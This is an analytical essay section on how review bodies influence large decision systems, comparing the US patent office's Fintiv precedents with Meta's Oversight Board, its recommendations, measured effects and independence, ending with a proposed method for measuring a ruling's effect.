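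Lawyers noticed the effect at once. Panels used the *Fintiv* factors to refuse more than fifteen petitions in the first two months, according to JD Supra's *Fallout from the Fintiv Precedential Decision*. The law firm Sterne Kessler says that the designation led to a spike in discretionary refusals. The annual figures are less clear:

| Year of petition (October to September) | Accepted | Refused on the merits | Refused by discretion |
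|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 61% | 25% | 13% |
| 2018 | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| 2019 | 57% | 23% | 19% |
| 2020 | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| 2021 | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| 2022 | 69% | 24% | 6% |
| 2023 | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 2024 | 72% | 21% | 7% |

Panels usually decide about six months after a company files, so they decided most of the 2019 petitions after the *NHK* designation but before *Fintiv*. Discretionary refusals had already risen from 14 to 19 per cent by then, and they rose by only one more point among the 2020 petitions. If precedent caused the increase, *NHK* seems to have contributed more to it than *Fintiv*. But the totals include refusals for unrelated reasons, such as repeated challenges to the same patent, so refusals under *Fintiv* could have grown while others shrank.

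Panels accepted 60 per cent of petitions in 2018 and 59 per cent in 2020. Discretionary refusals rose over that period while refusals on the merits fell. Perhaps panels were giving a new reason for refusing petitions they would have refused anyway, in which case the precedents changed their written reasons more than their decisions. Or petitions may have been getting stronger, and panels were refusing some they would otherwise have accepted. Outside conditions were also changing, as many patent owners had begun suing in a federal court in Waco, Texas, that set early trial dates.

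The clearest sign that the policy affected outcomes came when the office relaxed it. In June 2022 a new director, Kathi Vidal, issued guidance saying that an early trial date could not justify refusal when the other factors were neutral. A company could also avoid refusal by promising not to raise the same arguments in court. *Trending at The PTAB* (Ward and Cerulli, 2023) reports that panels used *Fintiv* to refuse only four petitions between the guidance and March 2023.

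Between the 2021 and 2022 petitions, discretionary refusals fell by 11 percentage points and acceptances rose by 11, while refusals on the merits barely changed. This is the pattern to expect if panels had been turning away good petitions because of the policy. Wilson Sonsini's *PTAB 2023 Year in Review* also links the higher acceptance rate to the fall in discretionary refusals. The guidance probably does not explain all 11 points, because some companies may have escaped refusal by making the promise before the guidance, and because the Waco court began sharing its new patent cases among more judges in July 2022.

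### New directors, new rules

The *Fintiv* decision stayed in force throughout, and only the guidance on interpreting it changed. On 28 February 2025 the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew the 2022 guidance and directed panels back to the original precedents, according to RPX's *Ongoing Fintiv Expansion Under Fire*.

Early figures suggest the trial date then influenced how panels weighed the other factors. In 52 cases where the date favoured refusal, panels found that the work already done in court favoured accepting the petition 34 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in the remaining cases. These figures come from Unified Patents' *2025 Q1 PTAB Discretionary Denial Report* (2025), and the company has an interest because it challenges patents itself.

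In March 2025 the office added more grounds for refusing petitions, including the owner's "settled expectations" when a patent has been in force for years. Companies asked the courts to intervene, arguing among other things that the office had applied this factor to petitions filed before it existed, according to JD Supra's *Unpacking Appellate Challenges to the USPTO’s Discretionary Denial Framework*. In October 2025 the next director, John Squires, began deciding himself whether to accept or refuse petitions, instead of leaving the decision to the panels.

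Apple, Intel and three other companies began challenging the *Fintiv* policy in court in 2020. The appeals court decided their case in February 2026, and Intel asked the Supreme Court to hear it that summer (*Intel v. Squires*, 2026).

### What the patent office had that the others lacked

The patent office was the easiest of the four systems to steer because it handled far fewer cases than the other agencies and its decision-makers were trained judges. It also gave its chosen rulings a different status.

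| System | Volume | Reviewer's power | Agency's response | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disability benefits | Almost 500,000 people cut off, 1981–84 | Precedent binding on courts in one region | Paid those who sued and kept its policy | About 200,000 restored on appeal, and a new law in 1984 |
| Robodebt | 794,000 debts in just over four years | Decision binding in one case | Accepted defeats and kept averaging | Over 400 adverse rulings, with averaging continuing until November 2019 |
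| US veterans' appeals | 85,288 decisions in 2018 | Memo to the judge before the decision | Kept the programme running and reported its accuracy | No appreciable effect on appeals or reversals |
| US patent petitions | 1,243 to 1,904 a year | Designated precedent binding on every panel | Applied the precedents and later guidance | Discretionary refusals rose from 14% to 20%, then fell to 6% |

Every panel of patent judges had to follow a designated decision in later similar cases. Robodebt officials recognised no such duty, and their only clear obligation was to carry out the order for the person who had won. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now tells all Australian agencies to learn from tribunal rulings. The US Social Security regulations of 1990 go further by committing the agency in advance to applying a court's ruling to people who did not sue.

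Publicity alone had less effect. The court decisions against Social Security were public, and the agency still ignored them for years. But because its defiance was also public, claimants' lawyers, Congress and even the government's own attorneys could act on it. Robodebt's critics had to establish that the scheme was unlawful without knowing that the tribunal had already found this hundreds of times.

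Control over the decision-makers probably mattered most. The patent board acts on authority delegated by the director, who can take it back, as Squires did. No outside tribunal had comparable power over the Robodebt software. But this control makes *Fintiv* a poor model for independent review. The director chose the precedents, explained how to read them and ran the organisation that had to follow them, so the designations worked much like a manager's instructions to staff. When the office changed its policy in 2022 and again in 2025, outcomes could change too, and the panel that wrote *Fintiv* had no say.

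## What Meta did with the Oversight Board's decisions

Unlike the director of the patent office, who could make every panel follow a chosen ruling, the Oversight Board can only order Meta to restore or remove one post. Anything further depends on Meta, which writes the rules, owns the software and reports on its own progress.

### Three promises

After a ruling, Meta must carry out the order on the post, act on identical posts if it judges that it can, and reply to the Board's recommendations within sixty days.

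Meta seems to have kept its promises to carry out the Oversight Board's orders and reply to its recommendations. The Board says so in its five-year report, and it would have had good reason to complain if Meta had ignored an order. Outsiders can also check the replies, since Meta publishes the date of each one. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta's own summary, counts 326 recommendations answered by the end of 2025.

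However, a reply can commit Meta to very little, because "assessing feasibility" counts as a reply. In a 2021 case about the Armenian genocide, the Board asked Meta to give priority in human review to appeals that rely on an exception to the rules. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether it could do this.

The promise about identical posts is much harder to check, because neither Meta's half-yearly appendix nor the Board's annual report gives the number of copies that Meta acted on. The best clue comes from two recommendations about labels. After a case about an altered video of President Biden, the Board asked Meta to label manipulated media and to put the label on every identical copy. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table of replies updated in August 2026, the company accepted this in full in April 2024 and has completed it.

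In 2025 the Board raised the matter again, in a case about manipulated audio of a supposed plot to rig elections in Iraqi Kurdistan. It asked Meta to put a "High Risk" label on every post containing the same audio, and this time Meta agreed only in part. The new request was slightly wider because it also covered similar manipulations, but the Board would probably not have mentioned identical copies if Meta had been labelling them all.

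### The 75 per cent figure

In its five-year report, the Oversight Board says that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of the more than 300 recommendations it has received from the Board. The Board had been more cautious a few months earlier in its annual report for 2024, where it said that 74 per cent of 317 recommendations were implemented, in progress or, by Meta's account, work the company already did.

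The annual report also breaks the recommendations down by status, as of August 2025:

| Status, as judged by the Board | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
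| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

These add up to 315, two short of the stated total. The first four rows make up 77 per cent, so the Board may have calculated its 74 per cent figure on a different date.

The Board could confirm at least partial implementation of 34 per cent of its recommendations. If all of Meta's unproven claims are true, the figure rises to 49 per cent. Some of these claims probably are true, because Meta can't publish evidence of changes to confidential guidance for reviewers. But the unproven group also includes work that Meta says it already did, and in those cases the Board's advice changed nothing. The 75 per cent figure is therefore correct only if "implemented" includes promises that Meta has not yet kept.

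The confirmed share has improved from 29 per cent in the previous annual report, but the number of recommendations that Meta omitted or reframed also grew, from 16 to 26.

### What Meta counts as complete

Meta classifies its replies to the Board's recommendations in five ways: it will implement the recommendation fully, it will implement it in part, it is assessing feasibility, it already does the work, or it declines. "In part" means Meta agrees with the overall aim and will do work related to the Board's guidance. A recommendation becomes "complete" once Meta has done what it promised, which may be much less than the Board requested.

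Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations. It marks 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, meaning they are unfinished but have a date for the next update. Meta closed the other two without acting on them. The 21 complete items are 24 per cent of the list, but this is not an implementation rate, because most recommendations that Meta finished or refused in earlier years no longer appear. Of the 66 open recommendations, 31 were still at the feasibility stage.

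Meta had promised to implement only four of the 21 completed items in full. Three of the four came from a single Iranian case, after which Meta added child marriage to its guidance on forced marriage. For the fourth, Meta reviewed the training data for a video classifier to check whether the data covered enough languages and conflicts.

Meta had promised to implement the other 17 only in part, and several of the results differ from what the Board wanted. For example, the Board asked Meta to notify Instagram users when it puts a warning screen over their posts. Meta first promised to do this in full, then reduced this to "in part". It now calls the work complete but acknowledges that it does not explicitly notify these users.

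In another case, the Board asked Meta to add "murzyn", a Polish word for Black people, to its list of slurs. Meta decided to treat the word as another name for a protected group. It will therefore remove attacks on people described by that word but, it seems, not the word on its own.

The Board also wanted a survey to show that at least 75 per cent of researchers could continue their work with the tool that replaced CrowdTangle, Meta's old service for tracking public posts. Meta closed that recommendation by citing user feedback and new features, but did not report a survey.

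Meta and the Board give contradictory accounts of Meta's response to one request. Meta had wrongly removed several posts about abortion in the United States, and the Board asked for accuracy data to find out whether the errors were isolated. It suggested a sample of 500 posts from Facebook and 500 from Instagram. Meta's table lists the request as partly implemented and complete, but the Board's five-year report says that Meta has not provided the data.

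Meta's appendix and its later table also give opposite statuses for two of the four recommendations from a case about sexualised AI images. One of the two is marked complete in the appendix but "assessing feasibility" in the later table, which looks like a clerical error.

### Does Meta accept only cheap changes?

If cost determined Meta's replies, the company would accept changes to the wording of its rules more readily than changes to its software. The appendix allows a rough test because it sorts recommendations into three types. Policy recommendations mostly concern the wording of rules. Enforcement recommendations concern software, reviewers and appeals, and transparency recommendations concern what Meta discloses.

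| Type | Total | Accepted in full | Accepted in part | Assessing feasibility | Declined | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 43 | 18 | 8 | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Enforcement | 30 | 4 | 14 | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| Transparency | 16 | 1 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

Meta had fully accepted 42 per cent of the recommendations on policy, 13 per cent of those on enforcement and 6 per cent of those on transparency. This fits the theory that changes are accepted more often when they are easier to make, although the list omits most of the recommendations Meta dealt with earlier.

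Meta can be slow even when a change is easy to make. It had completed only six of the 43 policy recommendations. Perhaps the easiest request was to add links to two American lists of terrorists wherever Meta's rules mention them. Meta agreed in June 2024, but its table still listed the change as in progress in August 2026. The company says it plans to make this change along with others to the same policy, so the delay probably reflects its priorities more than the work involved.

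Meta sometimes cites cost when it declines a recommendation. The Board asked for a tool to correct notices that tell users they broke the wrong rule. Meta found that such mistakes were infrequent and declined to spend more on them, citing "broader company priorities". Meta has acted on other requests about notices. According to the Board, Meta has told users since 2024 which specific policy it thinks they broke, and it now tells them when it removed a post at a government's request.

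Data on accuracy has been especially hard to get. After a case about homophobic violence in West Africa, Meta agreed to assess how accurately it enforces its ban on exposing people as members of at-risk groups. At the end of 2025, it still lacked the staff or resources to analyse the data. It was also still working on publishing results from its internal audits of hate speech enforcement, as it had promised. These results would be among the most useful data Meta could release, because outsiders could use them to check the effects of other changes.

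Meta declined outright ten of the roughly 130 recommendations that it answered between August 2023 and August 2026. The work required does not explain these refusals very well, because eight of the ten would have needed little or no new software. For instance, the Board asked Meta to explain how it weighs the factors that make a rule-breaking post newsworthy, and to name conditions that would automatically trigger its crisis protocol, both of which would have limited Meta's discretion.

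Meta also refused to suspend the accounts of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who had threatened his opponents in a Facebook video. The Board had issued a binding order to remove the video and a non-binding recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. A suspension takes almost no engineering, but it could have damaged Meta's relations with the Cambodian government.

### Questions that keep coming back

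A precedent should spare a review body from deciding the same question repeatedly. In a 2022 case, the Board held that an Iranian protest slogan, which literally wishes death on the country's supreme leader, was political rhetoric and not a threat. Meta agreed to allow the slogan during the protests. The Board also asked Meta to explain in its rules when "death to" statements in general are acceptable.

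The Board had to return to the phrase in 2024, in a case about Japan's prime minister. It says it has repeatedly overturned removals of political posts containing figurative threats. Meta is still reviewing its policy on "calls for death". It has moved the 2022 recommendation to its long-term list, and the next update is due in early 2027.

Meta's response resembles that of the agencies that accepted each defeat and kept their general policy, though Meta has been more open about it. It says publicly that the question is unresolved, and it has let the Board take part in the policy review. The question is also difficult, because some people who write "death to" a politician mean it.

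In 2023 the Board also suggested that Meta would make fewer mistakes if it sent appeals to a different reviewer. It asked Meta only to research the change and publish a decision on whether to make it. Meta reports in its table that it did this in full. The Board evidently found that the problem remained, because it later asked Meta to prohibit reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions. In January 2026, Meta replied that it was assessing whether this was feasible.

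### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta changed how it moderates content without involving the Board. It announced on 7 January that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and began to rely less on automated detection and more on user reports.

The Board could not stop Meta from changing its policies, because it can only advise on them. Courts are in a similar position, because a legislature can change a statute after losing a case. Unlike Meta, though, a legislature usually has to debate the change in public.

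The Board responded in a group of rulings that spring. It asked Meta to assess how the new hateful conduct rules might harm LGBT people, immigrants and people in poorer regions of the world, and to report on its progress every six months. In June 2025 Meta promised to assess whether this was feasible. Its table still listed the same response in August 2026, by which time two of the reports would have been due. Meta does say it assessed the risks before making the changes.

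The Board also challenged a presumption in Meta's guidance for reviewers. When a post makes a severe attack on a group, such as calling immigrants criminals, reviewers presume that it refers to a minority of the group unless the post says otherwise. The Board wanted Meta to reverse this, so that reviewers would treat the attack as aimed at the whole group unless it clearly wasn't, but Meta refused.

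Meta decided by itself to adopt Community Notes, and later asked the Board where to extend the programme beyond the United States. The Board identified circumstances in which Meta should not introduce the programme until it could show that it had reduced the risks. Meta accepted this advice in part in June 2026.

### The deepfake decisions of September 2026

On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes, realistic AI-generated videos of real people. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reported that they showed a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and that the Board also made nine recommendations. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reported that the Board wants Meta to prioritise AI content that users report.

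Meta mishandled the councillor's case at every stage before the Board took it. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* reports that the video made her appear to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. She and another person reported it and then appealed, but no human at Meta looked at it. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rules and did not need an AI label.

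Most of the Board's members thought it was hate speech because it accused refugees as a whole, while Meta said it accused only some of them. This is very close to the disagreement over the presumption that Meta had refused to reverse the year before. The Board could order the removal of this video, but the order does not change the presumption, so Meta's reviewers may well leave up the next one like it. (A minority of the Board thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech.)

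A majority also held that, if the video had not been hate speech, Meta should have given it a "High Risk AI" label. The Board had already given Meta a good deal of advice about such labels and about AI content in general:

| Meta's reply | The Board's advice | Meta's position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Label manipulated media instead of removing it, if it breaks no other rule | Accepted in full, complete |
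| August 2025 | Put the High Risk label on all copies of the same manipulated media | Accepted in part, complete |
| May 2026 | Use High Risk labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| May 2026 | Explain the penalties for not disclosing AI content | Assessing feasibility |
| May 2026 | Show users the recorded origin of AI content | Accepted in part, in progress |
| May 2026 | Write a separate set of rules for AI content | Declined |

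In June 2026 the Board also suggested ways to make it easier for ordinary people to report sexualised deepfakes of themselves, according to *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more to protect regular people* (Moon, 2026).

Meta made a substantial change by adopting labels after the Board recommended them. Deepfakes have also become more convincing since 2024, so the Board would probably have needed to return to the subject even if Meta had followed all its early advice. But several of the September criticisms concern steps Meta had not committed to in May, such as using the High Risk label more widely. The case of the councillor's video shows that the rules Meta adopted after the 2024 advice left a realistic fake of an elected politician without a label. It does not show that Meta broke a promise it made in May, because the video dates from November 2025.

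Meta had until 16 November to reply to the nine new recommendations. Its stated reasons for leaving the councillor's video up suggest that Meta and the Board disagree about the rules themselves, and better detection software would not resolve that disagreement.

### Rulings as levers

Carozza's view that a single ruling matters mainly as a way to address a wider problem fits this record well. In the deepfake cases, the Board's binding decisions removed two videos, and any benefit to other victims will have to come from its recommendations.

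The June 2026 case about a disabled account is an even clearer example. The Board upheld the ban, so only the principles it published with the ruling could change how Meta treats other accounts. The Board describes its power to review accounts as a pilot.

The Board can influence Meta in this way only if Meta wants to cooperate or fears the embarrassment of refusing. The Board acknowledges that its dealings with Meta involve "continuous advocacy and negotiation" and that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. It also negotiates its budget with Meta.

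### How independent is the Board?

The Board has a good case that its members can rule freely. Meta cannot take money back from the trust, and the Board chooses its own leaders. In 2025 its co-chairs also joined the managers of the company that runs it, which gives members more say over the budget. The Board's conduct also supports the claim, since it condemned Meta's deepfake rules less than four months after Meta topped up its funding.

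But the top-ups never last long. The payment announced in May 2026 was 13 million US dollars (heise, *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*), and it added only one year of funding.

The size of the cut is unclear because accounts of the 2024 pledge differ. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) describes it as at least $30 million a year for three years, whereas the chair of the Board's trust wrote of a contribution of $30 million. If Reuters is right, funding for the extra year is less than half the former annual sum. That would fit Platformer's report that Meta has signalled further reductions for 2027 and 2028 and that the Board's staff expect layoffs.

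No ruling shows that the Board has softened its conclusions to protect its funding, but its general statements give more reason for concern. Its five-year report, published in late 2025, does not mention the January 2025 changes to Meta's rules, which were among the largest in the Board's lifetime. The report also labels as "implemented" a figure that covers "implemented, in progress or already done". This may be innocent, since the report is mainly a list of achievements and the Board had already criticised the January changes in its rulings. But a high implementation figure makes both the Board and Meta look good, so neither has much reason to correct it.

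More clients would make the Board less dependent on Meta. According to Platformer, one option under discussion is a break with Meta, after which the trust would set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms. The Board's founders hoped from the start that other companies would use it, but by its fifth anniversary none had.

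## Whether the Board changed outcomes across the platform

A company can fully implement a recommendation without changing what happens to any post, so judging whether the Board steered Meta requires measuring outcomes. By October 2025, Meta listed twelve assessments of what the Board's recommendations had achieved, most based on its internal data. These cover a small share of the more than 300 recommendations and are not a random sample, so they are a poor guide to the average recommendation's effect.

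### The Iranian slogan

In January 2023, the Board ruled on the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", and Meta told its reviewers that month to allow the slogan, as the Board had recommended. The Board's five-year report credits this change with a 29 per cent increase in Instagram posts containing the slogan, a figure the Board reached by counting old posts rather than new ones.

According to an annex to the Oversight Board's report for early 2023, a consultancy called Memetica used CrowdTangle in October 2022 to collect public posts from the previous three months that contained the slogan. After Meta changed its guidance, the Board's staff searched again for posts from the same three months. They presumed that Meta had restored any post that appeared only in the second search. They found 18 such posts on Instagram and 20 on Facebook, where the change was not statistically significant.

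Growth in the protests cannot explain the difference, because both searches covered the same dates. The size of the increase is less certain. The first search found 94 Instagram posts and the second found 102, a rise of 8.5 per cent. The staff then excluded ten accounts, each with one post, because the accounts had disappeared by the second search and the staff couldn't tell why. That left 84 posts in the first set, which makes the rise to 102 an increase of 21 per cent. The annex gives a figure of 28.75 per cent, which may be an average across accounts, but doesn't show the calculation.

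According to the annex's figures, at least 12 of the 18 extra posts came from accounts that had no post in the first search. Meta may have removed each account's only post with the slogan and later restored it. But some accounts might have switched from private to public between the searches, or CrowdTangle might have started tracking them. The Oversight Board says it cannot confidently attribute the whole increase to restored posts.

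Even so, the Board probably did steer Meta's system here, on a small scale. The searches missed private accounts, so Meta may have restored many more posts than the Board could see. The recommendation also made the ruling's conclusion an instruction for reviewers, so this result is more closely tied to a precedent than any of the Board's other published figures are.

### "Shaheed"

The other independent measurement of the Board's effect followed a policy advisory opinion, in which the Board answers a general question from Meta without deciding a case. In February 2023 Meta asked about "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta removed posts that used the word for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, and it removed more posts over this word than over any other. The Board advised Meta to stop presuming that such posts broke the rules and to remove them only if they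 contained signs of violence or broke another rule. Meta changed its policy in response, according to its *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025), although SMEX complained that the company's reply was vague and its thresholds unclear.

The Oversight Board then used the Meta Content Library, the research tool that replaced CrowdTangle, to count posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. It found that the daily number was 19.5 per cent higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. The count was 31,498 posts across the two periods, so if the data cover every day, the number rose from about 72 a day to about 86.

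This count, unlike the Iranian one, compares months with different news. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, and people would probably have used the word more often after that under any policy. In January 2025, during the second period, Meta also began to rely less on automated detection in general. The count includes every use of the word, even though many were never at risk under the old policy.

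The policy change almost certainly kept some posts up, because the old rule had caused so many removals. The 19.5 per cent figure doesn't show how many, and it could understate the effect because it leaves out everyone whose posts get fewer than 50,000 views.

### Figures from Meta

Meta's cross-check programme gives posts by prominent users extra review before deciding whether to remove them. The posts stay up until the review is finished, which once took a long time because of a backlog. A video in which the footballer Neymar shared intimate images of another person without consent reportedly had 56 million views before Meta took it down. In a policy advisory opinion in December 2022, the Board told Meta to stop running the programme with a backlog.

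Meta says it cleared the backlog. For 90 per cent of the reviews created in the first half of 2023, resolution time was 96 per cent lower than in the second half of 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. The figure excludes the other 10 per cent, which may include the worst delays. The Board also wasn't the only source of pressure, since the Wall Street Journal had exposed problems with cross-check in 2021. In an update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta credited "other stakeholders" as well as the Board and mentioned steps it had already announced.

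Another policy advisory opinion, on sharing home addresses, led to a change in penalties. The Board had suggested letting users remove private information from a post after Meta took the post down. Meta says it built a broader program "in the spirit of this recommendation" (*Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*, 2025). People who break one of the less serious rules for the first time can now avoid a strike on their account by completing a short lesson. About 2.4 million people did so between January and April 2025.

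Those people would otherwise have kept their strikes, so outcomes changed. It is unknown whether the lesson improves behaviour, because Meta published no reoffending rates and had no comparison group. In Meta's survey of people who took the lesson, more than a third of respondents, or over 800,000 people, said Meta had misunderstood their post. Meta offers the lesson as an alternative to an appeal, so some of them may have given up the chance to get a legitimate post back in order to clear their record. If so, the lesson would also reduce the number of successful appeals, which outsiders can use to calculate a minimum error rate.

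Meta began adding AI labels to a wider range of content in May 2024, after the Board's case on an altered video of President Biden. Over 29 days in October 2024, users saw labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Users clicked a label about once for every 15,000 times Meta displayed one, though a label can inform people who don't click. Meta gives no earlier figure, and it attributes the labels to its own policy work and outside consultation as well as to the Board.

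The figures on notices are easy to misread. In 2021, in the case about Abdullah Öcalan, the Board asked Meta to tell users when it removed a post at a government's request. Turner describes improvements to those notices and, in the same passage, says notification rates rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram. Those increases are in percentage points and cover all removals under Meta's own rules. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 81 to 90 per cent on Facebook and from 79 to 95 per cent on Instagram between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. For posts that Meta restricted under local law after government requests, it gives a rate of nearly 100 per cent in 2025 but no earlier rate to compare it with.

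The number of notices on Facebook fell from about 890 million to about 710 million because Meta removed far fewer posts. The rate could have risen only because Meta stopped removing some kinds of post for which it rarely sent notices. This explanation is less likely on Instagram, where removals increased slightly. Meta attributes the improvement partly to regulation, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for removals.

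Two smaller measurements concern changes Meta made after recommendations in Board cases. After a 2022 case about a video of a sexual assault in India, Meta let more posts that raise awareness of harassment stay up behind a warning screen. It found over 15,000 qualifying posts in three months, but did not say how many it would have removed under the old policy. Meta also began warning users before they posted something that probably broke its rules. It sent warnings about more than 100 million pieces of content in twelve weeks, and users deleted the content at least 20 per cent of the time, according to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). Some users might have deleted their content without a warning.

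### How well the figures show steering

The table ranks the main measurements by how well they show that the Board changed the treatment of posts or users it never considered.

| Measured change | What the Board issued | Did outcomes change? | Did the Board cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 more Instagram posts with the Iranian slogan | Case ruling and matching recommendation | Probably, on a small scale | Probably |
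| 19.5% more widely viewed posts with "shaheed" | Policy advisory opinion | Probably, by an unknown amount | Probably, since Meta adopted the Board's approach |
| 2.4 million people avoiding a strike | Policy advisory opinion | Yes | In part, since the Board had asked for something narrower |
| 96% shorter cross-check reviews | Policy advisory opinion | Yes, in speed | In part, alongside press coverage and Meta's earlier plans |
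| AI labels on about 690 million posts in a month | Recommendation in a case | Yes, though few people clicked | In part, alongside Meta's own policy work |
| Notices for a larger share of removals | Recommendation in a case | Yes, in the rate | Unclear, because of regulation and fewer removals |

Meta's figures are much larger than the Board's, but most lack a comparison that would isolate the Board's influence. Together, the six measurements suggest that the Board is not purely symbolic, at least if we count its advice as well as its rulings.

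These results provide very little evidence about precedent. The policy advisory opinions involved no case. In the Biden case, the Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up, so the labels came entirely from the Board's advice. The notices also came from advice, since restoring the post about Öcalan didn't require Meta to notify anyone else. Only the return of the 18 Instagram posts resulted from a change that the ruling itself supported, and Meta made that change to carry out a recommendation.

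### Douek's criticism

Douek argued in 2024 that the Board mostly measures its effect on Meta, by tracking whether the company implements its recommendations, when it should measure its effect on people's lives. When Meta adds a definition of "pharmaceutical drugs" to its rules, for instance, nobody checks whether users are better off. She thinks the Board has little incentive to look further because effects on people are hard to measure, there is no agreement on which effects are good, and the results might be less impressive than a list of completed changes.

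She used the Board's figures on breast cancer posts to point out that sending more posts to human reviewers isn't necessarily an improvement. The same quarterly report contained the Iranian count, which did measure how much speech came back, and the Board published its "shaheed" figure after her article. Her criticism is therefore less true than it was, but it still applies to most of the published figures. The Board has also replaced its quarterly reports with annual ones, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Impact in Our Transparency Reports*. The Iranian figure came with a three-page explanation of the method, while the "shaheed" figure in the 2024 annual report came with a short note.

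Douek's second complaint is that the Board gives thin reasons, which limits how widely its rulings can apply. In June 2022 it approved a warning screen over a video of a wounded person in Sudan. Five months later it rejected one over a photograph of what looked like a dead body in Ukraine, and listed the Sudan decision among its sources without discussing it. In 2023 it approved a warning screen over a video of Armenian prisoners and casualties, and said little about the Ukrainian case except that the photograph was less graphic. Douek accepts that the three results may be consistent, but a moderator or engineer who has read all three decisions still can't tell how graphic an image has to be to need a warning screen.

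Lower-court judges and litigants would soon find such gaps in a court's opinions. The Board has no lower-court judges or litigants, and it decides so few cases that it rarely has to reconcile one with another.

Douek also accuses the Board of avoiding final answers in its hardest and most prominent cases. In 2021, for example, it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but left Facebook to decide how long the suspension should last. Caution can be sensible when a panel knows little about future cases, but a decision that leaves the main question open can't settle it in other cases.

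She also credits the Board with prompting Meta to commission an independent review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine, which found unintended bias that harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, and with getting Meta to commit to telling users about government requests. Campaigners had raised both issues for years without success. She thinks the Board improved with experience, moving from close readings of single posts to examining the systems behind them.

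She is less impressed by advice that needed no special expertise, such as telling Meta to translate its rules into Punjabi, and says the Board acts as a "glorified auditor" in such cases. That seems a little harsh. After the Punjabi case, Meta translated Facebook's rules into more than 20 other languages, and the Board says over a billion people speak the added languages. Nobody has measured how many of them read the rules or avoided a penalty as a result.

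### Has the Board protected free expression?

Even if the Board changes outcomes, people disagree about whether it improves them. A study published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined more than 100 of the Board's cases to see whether they had expanded free expression. Its author used to work on Meta's content policy team and had supported the Board's creation.

The results were mixed. The Board had corrected dozens of mistakes, usually by restoring posts, and made Meta's rules clearer. Among the cases that set broader policy, about 60 per cent expanded expression and 40 per cent restricted it, but the restrictive decisions tended to be more forceful and to set wider precedents. The study also found the Board let content stay up in 90 per cent of cases involving left-leaning speech but only 41 per cent involving right-leaning speech.

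That gap may be evidence of bias, but the Board's case selection could also produce it. Suppose the Board took ten left-leaning posts, nine of which Meta had removed by mistake, and ten right-leaning posts, six of which were clear threats that Meta had missed. A neutral panel would allow 90 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. The choice of cases might itself be biased, but we couldn't tell from the percentages. A fairer test would give the panel pairs of posts that differ only in their politics.

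The Board doesn't seem to have answered the study directly, but it has defended its general approach. Carozza said in 2025 that the Board doesn't want to censor content but will do so when there is a "substantial connection" to tangible harm, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*. In its five-year report, the Board says that human rights law strongly protects expression but allows some restrictions, such as to protect other people's rights. This defense explains why a restrictive ruling isn't necessarily a failure, but it doesn't address the charge of treating the two political sides differently.

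The study classifies the Board's decisions, so it can show which way the Board was pushing but not how much the platform changed.

### A test that could settle the matter

Before a ruling takes effect, an evaluator could assemble four sets of posts. The first would contain parallel cases, and the second would contain near misses, which look similar but fall outside the ruling. The third, for comparison, would contain a kind of post that the same software handles but the ruling doesn't affect. The fourth would be a random set of unrelated posts, which would reveal wider side effects. The evaluator has to choose all the posts in advance, because otherwise she could pick the ones that later came out well.

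Suppose the photo site's review body rules that pictures of nude statues can stay up. The evaluator draws 1,000 pictures at random for each set, and experts decide the right result for each picture without knowing what the software decided. She runs every picture through the software before the change and again a month after it.

| Set of 1,000 pictures | Type of error | Before | After | Change (points) |
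|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude statues (parallel cases) | Wrongly removed | 40% | 15% | −25 |
| Breastfeeding, which the rules allow (comparison) | Wrongly removed | 30% | 22% | −8 |
| Naked people posed as statues (near misses) | Wrongly left up | 5% | 11% | +6 |
| Other forbidden nudity (comparison) | Wrongly left up | 4% | 5% | +1 |
| Unrelated pictures | Either | 2% | 2% | 0 |

Wrongful removals of statues fell by 25 points, but the ruling doesn't deserve credit for all of that. Breastfeeding pictures also improved by 8 points, presumably because the site updated its software in other ways. If statues would have improved by the same amount without the ruling, the effect is

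(40 − 15) − (30 − 22) = 25 − 8 = 17 percentage points.

If users upload 25,000 pictures of statues a day, a drop of 17 percentage points in the share wrongly removed means 4,250 fewer wrongful removals daily. Had the site ignored the ruling, both categories would have improved by about 8 points, and the difference between them would have been close to zero.

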